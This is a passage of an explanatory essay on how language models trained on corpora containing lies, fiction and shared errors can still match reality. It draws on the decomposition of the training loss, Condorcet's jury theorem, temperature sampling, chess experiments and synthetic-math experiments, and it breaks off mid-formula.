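# Whether a language model's training text can match reality when it contains lies, fiction and shared error

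## What a language model learns from text, and three ways it could match reality

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large body of human writing, called the corpus, which usually mixes web pages, books, news articles, forum posts and computer code. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever a user types. If the user types the opening of a recipe or a conspiracy pamphlet, the model writes more of it. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples or rewards, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

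A language model's training corpus records what people wrote, and people lie, write novels and repeat mistakes that others around them share. Still, millions of people now ask these models about the world, and the answers are often right. Distinguishing two relations helps explain how this can happen and when it should fail. A statement has correspondence when it agrees with how the world is. It has consistency with the corpus when it agrees with what the training text states or makes likely. Pretraining directly optimizes consistency with the corpus, so any correspondence is a by-product.

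### The training objective

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out in its definitions:

$$p_\theta(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = p_\theta(x_1) \times p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \times \dots \times p_\theta(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

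Here $x_1$ is the first token and $x_n$ the last, the upright bar means "given", and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which are numbers. Training adjusts these parameters to make the corpus as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of $-\log p$ over every token in the corpus, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A token adds one bit to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, three bits if the probability was one eighth, and nothing if the model predicted it with certainty.

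The expected loss splits into two parts. For a distribution of text $P$ and a model $Q_\theta$, *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives the identity as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q_\theta), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q_\theta) = \sum_{s} P(s) \log \frac{P(s)}{Q_\theta(s)}$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect predictor. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example of "The food was", where the next word might be "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". No amount of training removes that uncertainty. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains it as the average number of extra bits needed to encode text from $P$ with a code designed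 for $Q_\theta$.

Training can change only the divergence, which is never negative and is zero exactly when the model's distribution equals the distribution of the text. So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the corpus, including anything false in it. The same holds for the finite training set that developers have. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) writes the decomposition with $P$ replaced by the observed frequency of each token after each distinct context in the data.

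Papers call $P$ the "true distribution" or the "ground truth", which can mislead newcomers because both terms refer to the distribution of text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), for example, explicitly defines the ground truth as the way humans generate the next word. Neither the entropy nor the divergence contains a term for the world that the words describe. Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that "models compress text, not reality". If every astronomy page in a corpus gave Mars three moons, a model that answered "two" would have a higher loss than one that answered "three".

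This result describes only the optimum, which real models do not reach. *A Mathematical Exploration* lists shortfalls in optimisation, in data and in what the model can express. Most long passages also occur only once in a corpus, so for a new question there may be no frequency to reproduce, and the answer depends on how the network generalises from similar text. The formula does not describe that generalisation, so a model could be somewhat more or less accurate than its sources. Krestnikov found small departures from pure frequency-matching, which varied with the kind of error in the text.

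### A corpus as a mixture of sources

A corpus has many authors, and they differ in reliability. A simple way to write this down is as a mixture:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{\text{sources}} P(\text{source}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{source})$$

Suppose 100 documents in a corpus answer a certain question. Seventy are casual pages, which are right 30% of the time, and thirty are reference works, which are right 95% of the time. A model that matches this corpus perfectly, with no information about which kind of document it is continuing, gives the true answer with probability 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.495.

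Whether the true answer is at least the most likely one depends on how the other 50.5% is divided. If all the wrong documents give the same answer, that answer is more likely than the true one by one percentage point. If the same share of wrong documents is split evenly among five different answers, each gets about 10% and the true answer is easily the most likely.

In the case with a single wrong answer, a model that matches the corpus has an average loss of 1.00 bit on this question. A model that assigns the truth 95% probability regardless of context has an average loss of 2.22 bits, because its loss is high whenever a casual page gets the answer wrong. The extra 1.22 bits are the divergence term, and further pretraining on these documents would remove them by making the model less accurate.

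The probability a model gives the true answer depends on the preceding text. Once that text signals a reference work, the weight on casual pages drops to zero and the true answer gets a probability of 95%. Text that reads like a casual page lowers it to 30%, and weaker clues give something in between. Suppose footnotes appear in 24 of the 30 reference works and 7 of the 70 casual pages, and that within each type they make no difference to accuracy. About 25 of the 31 documents with footnotes will be right, so a footnote in the context raises the probability of the true answer to roughly 80%.

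A model that can tell the two types of document apart also predicts better, with its average loss on the question falling from 1.00 bit to 0.70. The training objective therefore favours learning to infer the source from clues in the text, even though it contains nothing about truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of incentive in a simplified world where each passage makes two statements that are either both correct or both random. Let $\rho$ be the share of correct passages. When the number of possible answers is very large, a model that works out which kind of passage it is reading reduces its loss on the second statement by $H_2(\rho)$ bits, where $H_2$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. The reduction is greatest, at one bit, when half the passages are correct, and it is small when nearly all of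 them are correct or nearly all are random.

However, nothing in the 100 documents marks the reference works as accurate. The model learns that encyclopedic prose tends to go with one answer and chatty prose with another. The example stipulated, as a fact about the world, that the encyclopedic answer is true.

### Lies, fictions and mistakes

False sentences get into a corpus in several ways, which differ in what the writer believes and intends. The same sentence can belong to any of the four kinds below. Suppose a bridge has a dangerous crack, and four people write "The bridge is sound".

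| Kind | What the writer believes | What the writer intends | Who writes "The bridge is sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | The sentence is false | That readers believe it | A contractor who has seen the crack and wants to avoid the repair bill |
| Fiction | The sentence describes an invented world | That readers imagine it, without taking it as a report | A novelist whose plot needs the bridge to hold |
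| Random error | The sentence is true | To inform | An inspector who misread a gauge that day |
| Shared error | The sentence is true, as most people of the time or group also believe | To inform | An engineer who uses the standard formula of the period, which ignores metal fatigue |

During pretraining, a model receives sentences without the beliefs or intentions behind them, except for any traces these leave in the surrounding text or in the statistics of the whole corpus.

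The effect of errors on the mixture depends mostly on whether they agree with each other. When errors are random, one inspector misreads the gauge high and another low, so no single wrong figure gets much probability. Shared errors all give the same answer and can outnumber the truth, in which case a faithful model produces an imitative falsehood, a false answer that it gives because the training text makes it likely. Lies can be varied or shared, since people who lie separately will tell different stories, whereas a propaganda campaign repeats one. Fiction usually comes with signs of its genre, such as a title page, chapters and dialogue, and a model can condition on those signs, but an extract from a novel without them may look exactly like testimony.

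How a false statement is classified depends on its writer, so the same words can change category when someone else repeats them. If newspapers believe the contractor and repeat his claim in good faith, the corpus contains one lie and perhaps fifty honest errors. It may be impossible to tell from the text alone which is which.

### Correspondence, coherence and isolation

Philosophers studied the difference between agreement with the world and agreement among statements long before language models existed. The correspondence theory is the view that truth is agreement with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes its narrow form as the claim that truth is correspondence to a fact, which Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore defended in the early 20th century. Russell wrote in 1912 that a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact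 and false when there is none. In a 2009 survey of faculty at 99 leading philosophy departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned toward correspondence and 24.8% toward deflationary theories, which deny that truth is a substantial property in need of such an account. Critics ask what sort of fact a moral or logical truth could correspond to, and whether anyone can say what the relation of correspondence is. These disputes matter fairly little for a question such as whether a bridge has a crack.

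The coherence theory, the main traditional rival to the correspondence theory, holds that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. Philosophers disagree about what "coheres" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* notes that logical consistency alone is too weak, since two propositions can each be consistent with a set and still contradict each other. Better versions require the set to entail the proposition, or the propositions to explain and support one another.

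Russell raised the best-known difficulty for the coherence theory of truth in 1907. The proposition "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of propositions, and "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another, so a coherence theorist needs a reason to call the first one false. The usual reply is that a true proposition must cohere with a set of things people believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen is hanged. This reply may rescue the philosophical theory, but it is less useful for a training corpus, which contains sets of statements that nobody believes. A detailed novel about Austen's trial and execution would be one such set, and the training loss applies to its sentences just as it does to those of a biography.

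One can also accept that truth is correspondence and still treat coherence as evidence for it. The idealist philosopher Brand Blanshard thought this combination unstable. He argued in 1939 that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs is not guaranteed to match objective reality, so if coherence is the test of truth, truth itself must consist in coherence. Nicholas Rescher answered that this argument works only if coherence is an infallible test. If it is a good but fallible one, we should expect coherence and truth to diverge sometimes. Rescher's position seems right for language models too. A statement's agreement with a large body of text is evidence that it is true, and the strength of that evidence varies from case to case.

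The debate about coherentism, a theory of what justifies beliefs, bears on how well a language model could match reality in principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* sharply distinguishes this theory from the coherence theory of truth. According to the isolation objection to coherentism, if only the relations among beliefs matter, then experience has no essential role, and there is little reason to expect a coherent system to reflect the external world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* pairs this with the alternative systems objection, that for any coherent system there are conceivably others that are equally coherent and incompatible with it.

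Laurence BonJour made one of the most developed attempts to answer these objections in a 1985 book that combined a coherence theory of justification with a correspondence theory of truth. He relied on "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which arise without inference and appear to have an outside cause, as when someone looks up and finds that she believes there is a cup on the table. He proposed that a justified system must include the belief that such beliefs are likely to be true, so that observations would be justified by other beliefs within the system.

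Twelve years later he gave up the position. In *Haack on Justification and Experience*, BonJour (1997) concedes that such a system can contain "a semblance of empirical input" with no guarantee that the input is real. If the only support for treating a system's observations as observations comes from within the system, indefinitely many rival systems can contain the same support and describe the world in almost any way. In the book he had replied that a made-up system would lose its coherence once somebody believed and applied it. He later recognized that this reply depends on a person's direct awareness of her own beliefs, which a strict coherentist is not entitled to appeal to.

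The parallel with a corpus is fairly close. A corpus contains statements about its own reliability, such as that a journal checks its results, that a certain website is full of nonsense, or that a witness saw the crack herself. These statements are useful to a model, but they are also text that a forger could write. Comparing the documents with one another, however thoroughly, cannot by itself establish that any of them came from contact with the bridge.

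A real corpus has a better chance of matching reality than an arbitrary system of propositions, because many of its authors observed the world before they wrote. The isolation objection shows that coherence does not guarantee truth, but agreement can still be evidence. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when several unreliable witnesses independently report the same thing, their agreement makes the report highly probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, later Bayesian proofs showed that if no witness's report provides any support on its own, their agreement provides none either.

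Suppose three independent witnesses give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and there is no other evidence either way. If each is right 60% of the time, their shared answer is right 77% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, their shared answer is also right 50% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, like the casual pages above, their shared answer is right about 7% of the time. But if two of the 60% witnesses merely repeat the first, their shared answer is right only 60% of the time.

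Consistency with a body of text is good evidence that a claim matches reality when the writers were right more often than chance and made their mistakes independently. Random errors are independent, but shared errors and coordinated lies are not, and fiction isn't testimony at all. The loss function does not distinguish these cases, since it treats a copied sentence the same way as one based on independent observation.

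### Three senses of "matching reality"

When people ask whether a model's training text can match reality, they may have any of three things in mind.

- **Sense (a):** the corpus contains only true assertions.
- **Sense (b):** the model's most likely answer is true.
- **Sense (c):** the model has the information to separate true from false, and someone can get it to use that information.

The three senses can give different results for the 100 documents. Sense (a) fails because about half the documents are wrong. Sense (b) fails for a bare question if the wrong documents all agree, but holds if their errors differ or if the question is in the format of a reference work. Sense (c) is achievable even when (b) fails, because the model has separate probabilities for the two types of document. A user who knows that reference works are more accurate can word the prompt accordingly, and a developer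 can use post-training to make the reference-work answer the default.

Sense (a) concerns assertions, so a corpus full of novels could satisfy it, provided that nothing in the corpus presents the novels as fact. It is the most demanding condition on the text, but a model trained on text that meets it can still give wrong answers. In a calibration test, Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical text that contained no false rules, then measured how each model divided its probability among the correct solution and the false variants he had listed, 18 strings in all. A model with 86 million parameters put 99.7% on the correct solution, while one with 3.5 million put only 64.1% there and the rest on wrong strings that had never occurred in its training data. A corpus of only true assertions also lacks answers to questions that nobody wrote about.

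Whether a model matches reality in sense (b) depends on the question and the context, so we should be wary of saying that it does or doesn't in general. Most tests of factual accuracy come closest to measuring this sense, because they compare a model's answer with an answer key.

Sense (c) is the hardest to establish, because a model may separate statements by a property that only resembles truth. In the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues, "true" means the answer that occurs most often in the training data for a given subject. They describe the notion of truth that earlier studies found inside pretrained models similarly, as consistency with the majority of examples. A detector of majority answers also detects truth when most writers are right, but when most writers share an error, it would label the popular wrong answer true. Anyone who wants to use the model's internal distinctions therefore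 needs to know something about which ones match the facts, just as the user in the example had to know already that the reference works were the better source.

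## How training settles contradictions between documents

Documents in a corpus often give different answers to the same question, and pretraining has no step for determining which is right. Training on each document shifts the model's parameters slightly, making that document's wording more probable. After many updates, the model assigns some probability to each answer, and a sampling procedure picks the one the user sees. The outcome therefore depends on how often each answer occurs and in what kind of text, how much the wrong answers agree with each other, and how the developer samples from the model.

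### Number of mentions

Researchers studied frequency first, mostly on models that are now several generations old. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in a model's corpus that were relevant to each question in standard trivia datasets. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not simply harder.

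To check that the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had few, because neither model could answer those.

The count is rough. Of the 300 "relevant" documents the researchers read, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. They also counted only documents that mention the correct answer, so the study shows how much repetition helps a model learn a true statement but doesn't test true statements against false ones.

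Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied something closer to a contest between answers. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, complete simple factual sentences, and counted how many documents in its corpus contained both the subject and each possible answer. For "La Promesse was created in", GPT-J gave France, which shared 3,420 documents with the title, instead of the correct answer, Belgium, which shared 87. For the owner of Bell Labs, it gave Google (5,167 documents) instead of Nokia (1,744). In 38% of all its failures, the wrong word shared more documents with the subject than the right word did. The figure was 95% when the right word shared no documents with the subject. Some of that increase is automatic, since almost any plausible wrong word shares at least one.

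These failures can occur even when every assertion in the corpus is true, because thousands of pages can mention Bell Labs and Google together without claiming that one owns the other. A corpus that matches reality in sense (a) can therefore still make a false answer the most likely one, which is a failure of sense (b). In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu describe a similar bias when models learn new facts from a small amount of further training.

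Later models seem less prone to this, though not free of it. Kang and Choi found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate overall but still did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely occur together. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested how well models match the names of concepts to their identification codes, and found that accuracy rose with the number of web pages containing the pair. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, they tended to repeat the labels most common on the web, but GPT-4's errors showed no such pattern. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, concludes that failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist despite scaling.

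A model tends to recall a fact better the more often it appears in the training text, but there are many exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025) found both the tendency and the exceptions when it tracked individual facts through pretraining, with more careful counts than earlier work. Between one checkpoint and the next, its model lost about 5% of the facts that had just appeared in over 1,000 passages and learned about 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

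### Wording and agreement with other text

A language model can assign different probabilities to two claims that appear equally often in its training text because they are written in different styles. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two contradictory life stories, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. One version appeared in five texts of one style, and the other in five texts of another. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on these texts, then compared the probabilities it assigned to short, plain statements of the two versions. If style made no difference, each version would get the higher probability in half of the comparisons.

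Newspaper style won 63.9% of comparisons against the style of a novel and 60.7% against social media posts, while newspapers and scientific reports did equally well. Correct spelling won 59.5% against poor spelling. Newspaper style still won 64.8% of the time when the test sentences read like a novel, so a resemblance to the test sentences does not explain its advantage. In the Pythia family of models, the advantage of newspapers over social media grew with model size.

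Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features of a text predict whether it agrees with the rest of the data. They tested this by attributing the biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. They then added neutral texts about some of the people and varied how often these supported each group. When both groups had equal support, the model favoured neither on the remaining people, for whom there was no supporting text. As one group gained more support than the other, the model increasingly favoured it on those people too. This happened even when the groups differed only in whether the newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

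The same method worked on styles that the model had learned to favour in pretraining. The model stopped favouring newspapers over novels when both had equal support from other texts, and it favoured novels when they had nine supporting texts for every one that newspapers had. So the model's bias towards formal prose probably exists because formal prose agreed with most of its corpus. The bias makes answers truer only to the extent that most of the corpus is right. These experiments used further training on invented biographies, and Li and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to real data. They lacked the computing power to run the equivalent test in pretraining.

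### What happens to the losing answer

Training does not seem to delete the less probable answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B, on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as the university they attended. A control copy of each model was trained on only one biography per person.

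Researchers can decode a provisional prediction from each layer of a language model. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain up to about layer 40. After that, the control copy's predictions continued towards complete certainty, while those of the copy trained on contradictions became less certain as some probability moved to competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern.

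Pham and colleagues could often make the conflicted copy switch answers by replacing the output of one late attention layer with the corresponding output from the control copy. With the best choice of layer, this worked in 21% to 67% of cases for the invented people, depending on the model, but in only 14% to 43% for contradictions about real subjects. The results for invented people may therefore not describe how a model stores a real dispute. At least in these small models, though, both answers remain after training, and the model selects between them each time it responds.

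A user may see no sign of this competition. Models' answers often don't mention disagreement even when the conflicting documents are in the prompt, where they are much easier to compare. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that when the prompt contained about 1,000 words of documents and an instruction to give only a name, almost every answer left out the alternative. Without that instruction, more answers pointed out the contradiction, but a large majority still did not.

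### Condorcet's jury theorem

If the most common answer tends to win, then a model's accuracy depends on how often the most common answer is true. The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about this in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind. Suppose that $n$ voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that $n$ is odd so that there are no ties. Every voter is right with the same probability $p$. The votes are also independent, which means that one voter's mistake makes another voter's mistake neither more nor less likely. The majority is then right with probability

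$$M(n, p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right. If $p$ is above one half, $M$ increases as voters join and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, $M$ decreases towards 0. At exactly one half, extra voters make no difference.

If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, an average of 60.6 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. With 11 such voters, it is right 75% of the time. By symmetry, if each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A fairly small change in individual accuracy, from below one half to above it, can therefore make the majority almost always right instead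 of almost always wrong.

A training corpus does not satisfy these assumptions very well. Its writers differ in accuracy, which is usually harmless as long as they are better than chance on average. Questions also tend to have more than two possible answers, which makes it easier for the true answer to get the most votes. If 40% of 101 independent writers give the true answer and the rest divide evenly among six false ones, the true answer comes first more than 99.9% of the time, even though most of the writers are wrong. The lack of independence matters much more. Writers copy from each other and learn from the same teachers, so a thousand documents may contain only a handful of independent votes.

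### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

Pretraining alone does not turn the corpus into a vote. If 60% of the documents on some question give one answer, sampling directly from a model that matches the corpus returns that answer 60% of the time. But developers can change the probabilities before sampling, with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. In the usual formula, the probability of an answer $a$ becomes

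$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. In practice software applies this to one token at a time, but the principle is easiest to see with whole answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0.1 to 98% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely answer takes all the probability, which has the same effect as counting the documents and reporting the winner. Always choosing the most likely next token is known as greedy decoding.

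Together with Condorcet's theorem, this shows how a model can be more accurate than the people who wrote its corpus. A corpus might contain, for each of many yes-or-no questions, 101 documents by independent writers who are right 60% of the time. A model that matches this corpus perfectly is also right 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near a temperature of zero, it gives the answer found in most of the documents, which is right for about 98% of the questions. But if the writers are right only 40% of the time, the same change in temperature lowers the model's accuracy from 40% to about 2%.

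### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this effect in *Transcendence* (2024) using chess, where skill can be measured precisely. They call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms the best of the experts who produced its training data. They first prove that this cannot happen at a temperature of 1 in their setting, where every expert contributes equally to every kind of input. A perfectly trained model then reproduces the average of the experts, which cannot exceed the best individual.

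At low temperature, a model can play better than any of the experts it learned from, and the experts don't need to be right most of the time. In one case in the proof, several experts each play perfectly in their own type of position and at random in all others. Suppose there are ten such experts and 20 legal moves, one of which is best. The expert who understands the position always plays the best move, and the other nine each play it one time in 20. The best move therefore gets 14.5% of the model's probability and every other move gets 4.5%. A model that always picks the most likely move plays every position perfectly, although each expert guesses in nine types of position out of ten. This depends on the guesses being random, because if the nine shared a habit of playing the same bad move, the model would pick that move instead.

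Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The training data contained only the text of the games, with no board, rules or player ratings. One model was trained on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and a third on games between players rated up to 1500. The team then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of strength.

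| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 | Better than every player it learned from? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 (about 1450 elsewhere in the paper) | Yes |
| 1300 | About 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | Did not exceed 1500 | No |

The improvement in the first model came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. It chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

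Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied less in the games with the 1500 limit than in those with the lower limits. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes them. That explanation is plausible, though it rests on three datasets that also differ in other ways. If it is right, the third model reached the limit that Condorcet's theorem predicts, because most of the players shared the remaining weaknesses.

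Chess is a favourable case for this kind of averaging, since players are trying to win and have no reason to record false moves. Zhang and colleagues also report that low temperatures improved several language models' scores on a reading test. Each question on that test comes with the passage that contains the answer, so the result provides little evidence about contradictions in a corpus. The researchers claim only that the method removes errors, and present no evidence that it leads to new reasoning.

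### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

Low temperature helps only if the true answer is already the most likely one. Krestnikov designed the most direct test of whether pretraining itself shifts probability towards the truth when true and false answers are equally common. He generated 5,000 mathematical problems and trained models from scratch on a corpus that contains every problem twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. The two solutions have the same format, so neither frequency nor style indicates which is right.

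In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. A solution that should end in $2x + 15$ might end in $2x + 11$, and the next solution has an unrelated error. In the other version, the errors are coherent, because every solution to a given type of problem applies the same wrong rule. One such rule expands $a(b + c)$ as $ab + c$, so $3(2x + 5)$ always becomes $6x + 5$.

The usual way to score such a model is pairwise. The experimenter takes the correct solution and one incorrect solution, and checks which of them the model finds more probable. This flatters the model when errors can take many forms. Suppose that a model has no preference at all and gives half its probability to the correct answer and half to errors, but cannot predict which of 12 possible errors will appear. Each error then gets about 4%, so the correct answer wins every pairwise comparison with 50%. Krestnikov avoids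 this by adding up the probabilities of all the false solutions that his error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. A score above 50% means the model favours the correct answer more than the corpus does.

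| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise score | Random errors, share | Coherent errors, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine points more than its frequency warrants. The same model's pairwise score was 37 points above chance, a margin about four times as large. The smaller models show no preference for the truth on the share measure, despite their high pairwise scores. Their shares are well below 50% partly because small models assign probability to wrong strings that never occurred in training. Even after training on a corpus with no false solutions, the smallest model gave such strings about a third of the probability, which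 could hide a modest preference for the truth. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

When the errors were coherent, models of all four sizes showed no preference for the truth. They gave the correct solution more probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of problems, and Krestnikov traces most of the shortfall from 50% to the length of the solutions. The false ones were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

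When errors were coherent, models favored the more common answer to a problem. In models with 3.5 million parameters, the false solution won 72% of pairwise comparisons when it made up 60% of the corpus, and 90% when it made up 80%. Pairwise scores are a fair measure for coherent errors because a single false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem. Large numbers of random errors did much less damage. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model would have given correct solutions a 20% share if it had followed frequency, but the measured share was 36%.

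The result for coherent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. He trained models on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs. The models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs. A matching test with random replacements cannot be interpreted, because there are too many possible false paragraphs to add up their probabilities.

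### Compression and predictability

Krestnikov originally proposed that compression explains the contrast between random and coherent errors. Training a predictor is mathematically close to compressing the data, and a true rule compresses thousands of correct answers into one short description. Random errors have no such description, so a model has to memorise each one. A coherent false rule is as short as the true one, which would explain why it survives. If so, the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly training should favour the truth.

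Two experiments seemed to confirm that training favours truth more strongly as the false system gets more complex, but the effect did not appear in the share measure. In the first, errors followed false rules chosen at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at 48% because the extra rule only divided the false probability into smaller pieces. In the second, a single false rule added an offset to the result of a multiplication, taken from a table of between one and 64 numbers. As the table grew, the share over all the possible false answers fell from 56% to 51% at 86 million parameters. It would have risen from 56% to 72% if it had counted only the false answer actually in the corpus. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim and kept compression only as a possible interpretation.

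The share did depend on whether the model could predict which error it would see. In a further experiment, Krestnikov scored every model against the same set of about 17 possible false answers per problem, and varied the rule for choosing which of them appeared in the corpus. When the choice was random, the share was between 54.5% and 56.8% in models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, a pattern a model can learn, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the error depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 50%.

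At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still received 65% of the probability in a direct comparison with the one false answer that the corpus used, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models came to favour the predictable falsehood. The correct answer's share is low when measured against the whole false set because the other false answers also received some probability. This may reflect a move towards the false system or just less confidence in the correct arithmetic, and the saved data cannot distinguish the two.

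One case in the multiplication experiment is an exception to the finding that coherent errors survive. With a table of just one number, the false rule is as consistent as a rule can be, yet the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. The rule spoils only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution valid, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why it loses probability when other coherent rules do not. So coherence alone does not fully determine whether a false rule survives. The correct solution also won 60% to 71% of pairwise comparisons when solutions to coherent-error problems included steps that checked the result against other mathematics, though Krestnikov has not measured the share in that condition.

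This evidence comes from one author's preprint, which tests models of at most about 3 billion parameters on text that is nearly all synthetic mathematics. The nine-point preference may depend on the type of network, since a model with the older GPT-2 design and 413 million parameters barely exceeded 50%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Still, the central comparison is well controlled, and the coherent-error result fits the training objective, which does not reward a model for favouring one of two equally frequent and equally predictable answers.

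### Which errors training removes

When errors are varied, they split the probability among them, so the true answer can be more likely than any single error, and greedy decoding then selects it. This split probably helps the true answer more than the nine-point shift does. Krestnikov saw its effect when his models wrote out solutions by greedy decoding. At 12 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 46.7% of problems and those trained with coherent errors solved 31.7%, although neither group favoured the truth on the share measure.

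Training followed by low-temperature sampling can therefore remove a false answer from a model's output if several documents address the question, their mistakes differ, and the true answer is more common than any one false answer. Misread gauges, typing errors and individual lapses of memory often meet these conditions. The corpus still contains the mistakes, and sampling at a higher temperature can bring them back.

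A false answer generally survives training if it is the same wherever it appears and at least as common as the true one. When the two are equally common, the outcome is close to chance, so modest extra repetition or a more formal style can decide it. Even a random error survives if it appears in the only document on its subject, because no other document contradicts it. A model can also give a false answer that no document asserts, simply because certain words often appear together.

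## Errors that most writers share

A popular misconception is an everyday example of the coherent errors that survived training in Krestnikov's experiments. If most people who write about a topic share a false belief, a larger corpus gives a more precise estimate of how common that belief is, but a model trained on it will still repeat it.

### The effective number of sources

A simple formula estimates how many independent sources a corpus is worth when its writers' errors are correlated. Score each writer on a long list of questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $r$ be the correlation between two writers' scores. It is 0 if one writer's mistakes give no clue to where the other goes wrong, and 1 if both are always wrong on the same questions. Suppose that $r$ is the same for every pair of writers, and that a single writer's score has variance $\sigma^2$. The average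 of $n$ scores then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

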